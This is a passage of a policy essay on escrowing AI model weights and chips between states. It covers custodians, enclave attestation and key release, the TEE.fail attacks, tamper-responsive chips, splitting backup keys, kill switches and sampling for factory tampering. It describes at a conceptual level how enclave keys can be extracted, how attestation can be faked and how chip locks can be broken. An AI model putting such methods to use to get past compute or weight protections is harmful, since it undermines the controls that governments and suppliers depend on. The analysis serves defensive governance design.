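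Countries other than the host can also create obstacles. The IAEA's fuel bank is in Kazakhstan, which is landlocked, so the agency negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* reports that the agency's board approved a transit agreement together with the host-state agreement. A custodian could send a key share over the internet, but replacement chips would have to cross borders, and a transit country could stop them.

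An international body that held the whole key would also be a single custodian, and its members could put pressure on it. The United States contributed $49.5 million of the fuel bank's $150 million, almost a third. A body that relied on the incumbents for a similar fraction of its budget might hesitate to open an escrow against their wishes. Giving the body only one of several key shares would be safer.

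In 2026 Kazakhstan came up as a possible custodian for Iran's enriched uranium, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*. Al Bayan reports that specialists thought this would require a separate legal framework because Iran had enriched the uranium to 60 percent. The agreement for Kazakhstan's fuel bank covers uranium enriched to no more than 4.95 percent. Existing immunities probably would not cover model weights or AI chips without a new agreement either.

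Kazakhstan also has to provide the police or other guards that protect the uranium warehouse, so they would already be under its control if it decided to break its promise.

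## Physical seizure of chips and weights

A government whose guards seized an escrow site would gain less than if they had seized a uranium warehouse. Uranium is useful to whoever holds it, but an encrypted file is worthless without the key, and a locked chip computes only as much as its lock allows. A recipient might still seize the machines to get access before year five, or an incumbent might do so to keep the recipient from ever getting access.

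| What a state takes | Recipient that wants early access | Incumbent that wants to prevent access |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Gains nothing without the key | Gains nothing if the recipient has other copies |
| A key share | Needs one share fewer from others | Leaves one share fewer for the opening |
| Chips running the model | May be able to extract the weights | Stops the model |
| Chips with limited use | Gains computing power if it can break the locks | Stops the chips |

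A recipient with escrowed chips in its own buildings could seize them without a raid by sending the inspectors home. An incumbent would have to attack or sabotage a site abroad, unless it hosted the chips itself. It would find chips easier to destroy than files, because the recipient can store copies of an encrypted file in fifty towns but can't copy 100,000 chips and would struggle to hide the data center that holds them.

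### Running a model without reading it

A sealed file is useless to the recipient for five years. With enclaves, the recipient could run the model in its own data center from the start, while the weights stayed hidden from it until the opening.

Companies already sell services based on enclaves. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes one from the Canadian company Cohere, which says that even it can't see the data customers send to the model. An escrow would instead have to protect the supplier's weights from the customer who runs the machine. A whitepaper on Anthropic's website sets out design principles for systems that protect users' data, the weights, or both.

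The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in 2026, is meant for suppliers who send weights to machines they don't control. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains how it ties the release of the key to attestation:

1. The model's builder encrypts the weights. The builder and a custodian sign a policy that lists the approved software and the evidence a machine must provide.
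2. The customer's machine loads the software into an enclave and asks the custodian's key broker for the key.
3. The broker sends a new random challenge. The enclave answers with signed evidence about its hardware and software, tied to that challenge so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The broker compares the evidence with the policy. If anything differs, it refuses to release the key.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the key so that only this enclave can read it.
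6. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes much the same procedure for Nvidia's chips. According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the procedure should stop the machine's operators from reading the weights through their normal administrative access. They can still switch the machine off or refuse to start it.

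WCM also requires the enclave to renew its authorization regularly, and to stop serving the model and wipe the key if it fails to. The broker's operator could therefore end the recipient's access by not responding, as the licensor could with Petrie's off-switch. A recipient might accept this for the first five years if it was sure to be given the key in year five.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on protected AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration proves less because, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), it uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. In Siddique's run, the broker released the placeholder key to the approved software and refused it to an altered version. He cautions that approval doesn't make software safe, since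 an approved program with a function that exports the weights will still have that function inside the enclave.

An enclave also exposes the weights in a way that a sealed file does not, because the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. For five years, readable weights would be inside machines in the recipient's building. If the enclave failed, the recipient would have the weights early, without any custodian's help.

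### The enclave failures of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel's and AMD's main enclave systems. It requires physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers could also obtain keys that undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, then run AI workloads outside the enclave while appearing to run them inside.

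Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a report that TEE.fail defeated the latest protections from all three companies. Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with an older type of memory. According to CyberInsider, the TEE.fail researchers built their equipment for less than $1,000.

SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both published advisories, but SC Media says neither company intended to issue mitigations. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks among the threats that its system doesn't cover. This position is defensible for a cloud business, whose customers can expect the provider to guard the building and protect its reputation, but in an escrow the building's owner may be the attacker.

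Stolen keys also make the key broker less reliable because, as Help Net Security notes, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the original hardware or from someone who has extracted the key. A broker can reject a key it knows was stolen, but a recipient that had stolen one would not disclose the theft.

These attacks could also harm the recipient. If an enclave in the incumbent's building tested the model before sealing it, as in the trials described earlier, the incumbent could use a stolen key to sign false test scores for a weaker model. The two sides could reduce this risk by choosing the machines at random and running the tests in a third country with inspectors from both sides present.

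### One device or ten thousand

Aarne and Petrie sort attacks on flexHEG chips by how many devices the attacker has to compromise. Extracting a powerful model may take only one. A few are enough to break rules on deploying or fine-tuning models, though only on a small scale. Getting around limits on developing new models takes a large number. A thief can copy a stolen model without limit and run it on any suitable chips, while each unlocked chip adds only its own computing power.

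At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the number of unlocked chips determines how soon a state could reach the proposed training cap of 10²⁴ operations:

| Unlocked chips | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days |

Petrie designed his embedded off-switch to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. The main adversary he considers is a well-funded non-state group, such as a secret project with $1 billion, or $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips. He treats a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them as a more ambitious case, but this would be the normal case for an escrow in the recipient's territory.

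Petrie's target of 10,000 chips suits a limit on the largest models better than a cap of 10²⁴ operations. By Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 10,000 chips would need at least 40 months to train a comparable model. But a state that unlocked only 1,000 chips would reach the cap within a month.

Suppose that a recipient has 100,000 chips, and that each attempt to break into a chip has a 1 percent chance of success and otherwise ruins it. If the recipient wanted the weights, it would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success after 300 attempts, using 0.3 percent of its chips. If it wanted computing power and tried every chip, it would end up with about 1,000 unlocked chips and 99,000 ruined ones.

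This protection depends on the attacker having to repeat the work for each chip. A software bypass, like NiceHash's for mining, can unlock a whole fleet at once. Ansari compares the two main hardware designs similarly. Petrie's blocks force an attacker to defeat many circuits, but they are spread across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. The flexHEG processor is easier to enclose, but an attacker has to defeat only that processor to defeat the whole device.

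### Chips that disable themselves

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert attackers, who need to keep their tampering secret, from overt attackers, who don't. An enclosure that shows when it has been opened can deter a covert attacker, provided that someone inspects it. It offers no protection against a recipient that later expels the inspectors. For that case, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to detect tampering and permanently disable the AI chip before the attacker can bypass the rules or extract the keys.

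Ansari argues that AI treaties should aim for reliable evidence of tampering, as IAEA inspections do, because no hardware is absolutely tamper-proof. This is reasonable for limits on computing power. If a state needs 29 days to reach the cap with 1,000 unlocked chips, inspectors who come every week have time to notice. Evidence of tampering is much less useful for weights, because the recipient could copy the model before the next inspection.

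A chip that disables itself when it detects tampering keeps its contents from the attacker, but the recipient also loses the chip. If the recipient did the tampering, the incumbents may consider the loss deserved. However, an incumbent that only wanted to prevent access could send saboteurs to trigger the response, without stealing a key or removing any chips.

False alarms would do the same damage by accident. If 0.1 percent of the recipient's 100,000 chips disabled themselves by mistake each year, the recipient would lose about 500 in five years, far fewer than the 23,000 lost to ordinary failures in the earlier example. A fault common to all the chips would be more serious. An earthquake or a badly planned repair might set off thousands of enclosures in one afternoon, and the recipient would have to ask the incumbents for replacements.

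The designers could choose a milder response that erased the keys but left the chip intact. The recipient could then restore the chip if someone supplied new keys. The incumbents would have to decide whether to believe the alarm was false, which would give them another opportunity to delay.

### Backups of the keys

Lost devices matter less if the keys also exist elsewhere. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every key that can sign licenses, the chips would be disabled permanently. He recommends encrypted backups in several places. To prevent theft, he suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys.

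The two recommendations belong together because every complete backup gives a thief another target. Suppose each storage site has a 5 percent chance of losing its copy and a separate 5 percent chance of being robbed, and what happens at one site doesn't affect the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that the key is lost | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One complete copy | 5% | 5% |
| Three complete copies | 0.01% | 14% |
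| Three shares, any two of which recover the key | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Dividing the key protects it much better against both loss and theft than keeping one complete copy. Keeping three complete copies makes loss even less likely, but makes theft about twenty times as likely as with three shares. These figures are too optimistic for a war, because an incumbent could strike all three sites on the same night. Placing the sites in different countries would make this harder, particularly if the incumbent would have to attack its own allies.

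If the recipient has a backup of the sealed file and enough key shares survive, it can still open the weights after losing its data center, but it needs other chips to run them. If an incumbent encrypted the model only for chips that have since disabled themselves, the recipient loses the model as well as the computing power, so someone should keep a key that doesn't depend on any particular chip.

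### Kill switches in the data center

The kill switches in Forethought's plan for a joint project are there in case the United States seizes the data centers it hosts. MacAskill's summary gives the leaders of all nine founding members access to them, but doesn't specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, the project would be exposed to the worst judgement among nine governments. With a 1 percent chance per year that any given government triggered a shutdown by mistake or in a quarrel, the chance of at least one in five years would be

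1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 36%

because nine governments over five years make 45 chances. If six of the nine had to agree, accidents would be rarer, but three reluctant allies could protect an American seizure by refusing to join the other five. The six would also have to decide before soldiers reached the equipment.

The switches would be in buildings on American soil. If a switch needed a signal from abroad to shut down the data center, the United States could cut the cable first. The designers could instead make the data center stop when a regular signal from abroad failed to arrive. Each foreign founder might then be able to shut it down by withholding its signal, but a broken cable might also shut it down by accident.

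If the switch only cuts the power, the new occupants can restore it. If it destroys the chips, the United States gains nothing by seizing them, but the other founders lose half of their shared computing capacity. Neither kind of switch protects weights that someone has already copied out of the building, so the plan also relies on dividing the encrypted weights among the founders.

In the five-year bargain, a recipient whose chips were in an incumbent's territory might ask for a similar switch. If the recipient could destroy the chips, the incumbent would have less reason to seize them for its own use, but the switch wouldn't deter an incumbent that only wanted to keep the recipient from using them.

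### Tampering before delivery

A state that can alter chips in the factory doesn't have to seize them. A recipient could arrange for some chips to leave the factory with weak locks, or an incumbent could add a hidden off-switch. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from the main blocs watch production, and that someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor.

They would also subject a random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000, to much more thorough tests, including detailed images of the chip. If p is the share of devices in the sample and n is the number of compromised ones, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

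1 − (1 − p)^n

For 1,000 compromised devices this gives

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but their footnote wrongly describes the formula as the probability that the sample includes *none* of the compromised devices. That probability is (1 − p)^n, or 37 percent.

| Compromised devices | Chance that at least one is in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
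| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The sample would almost certainly expose an attempt to weaken the locks on 10,000 chips, but it would almost certainly miss a single weakened device, which might be all a recipient needs to extract a model. To catch one bad chip with 95 percent probability, inspectors would have to test 95 percent of all chips, and Petrie's version of the test takes each chip apart.

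The formula also assumes that the testers recognize every compromised device they test. If they missed half of these devices, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall from 63 to 39 percent. Comparing a chip with the approved design also can't reveal a weakness in the design itself. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

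Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each side, when blocs can't agree on a design they all trust. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their results differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. But either side could build its processor to give a wrong result on command, which would let it lock the device whenever it chose.

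They would also assign finished devices to customers at random, so that nobody could arrange to receive a compromised batch. In an escrow, the recipient could draw its 100,000 chips at random from a production run that also supplied the incumbents. To hide an off-switch in the recipient's chips, an incumbent would then have to put it in its own chips too.
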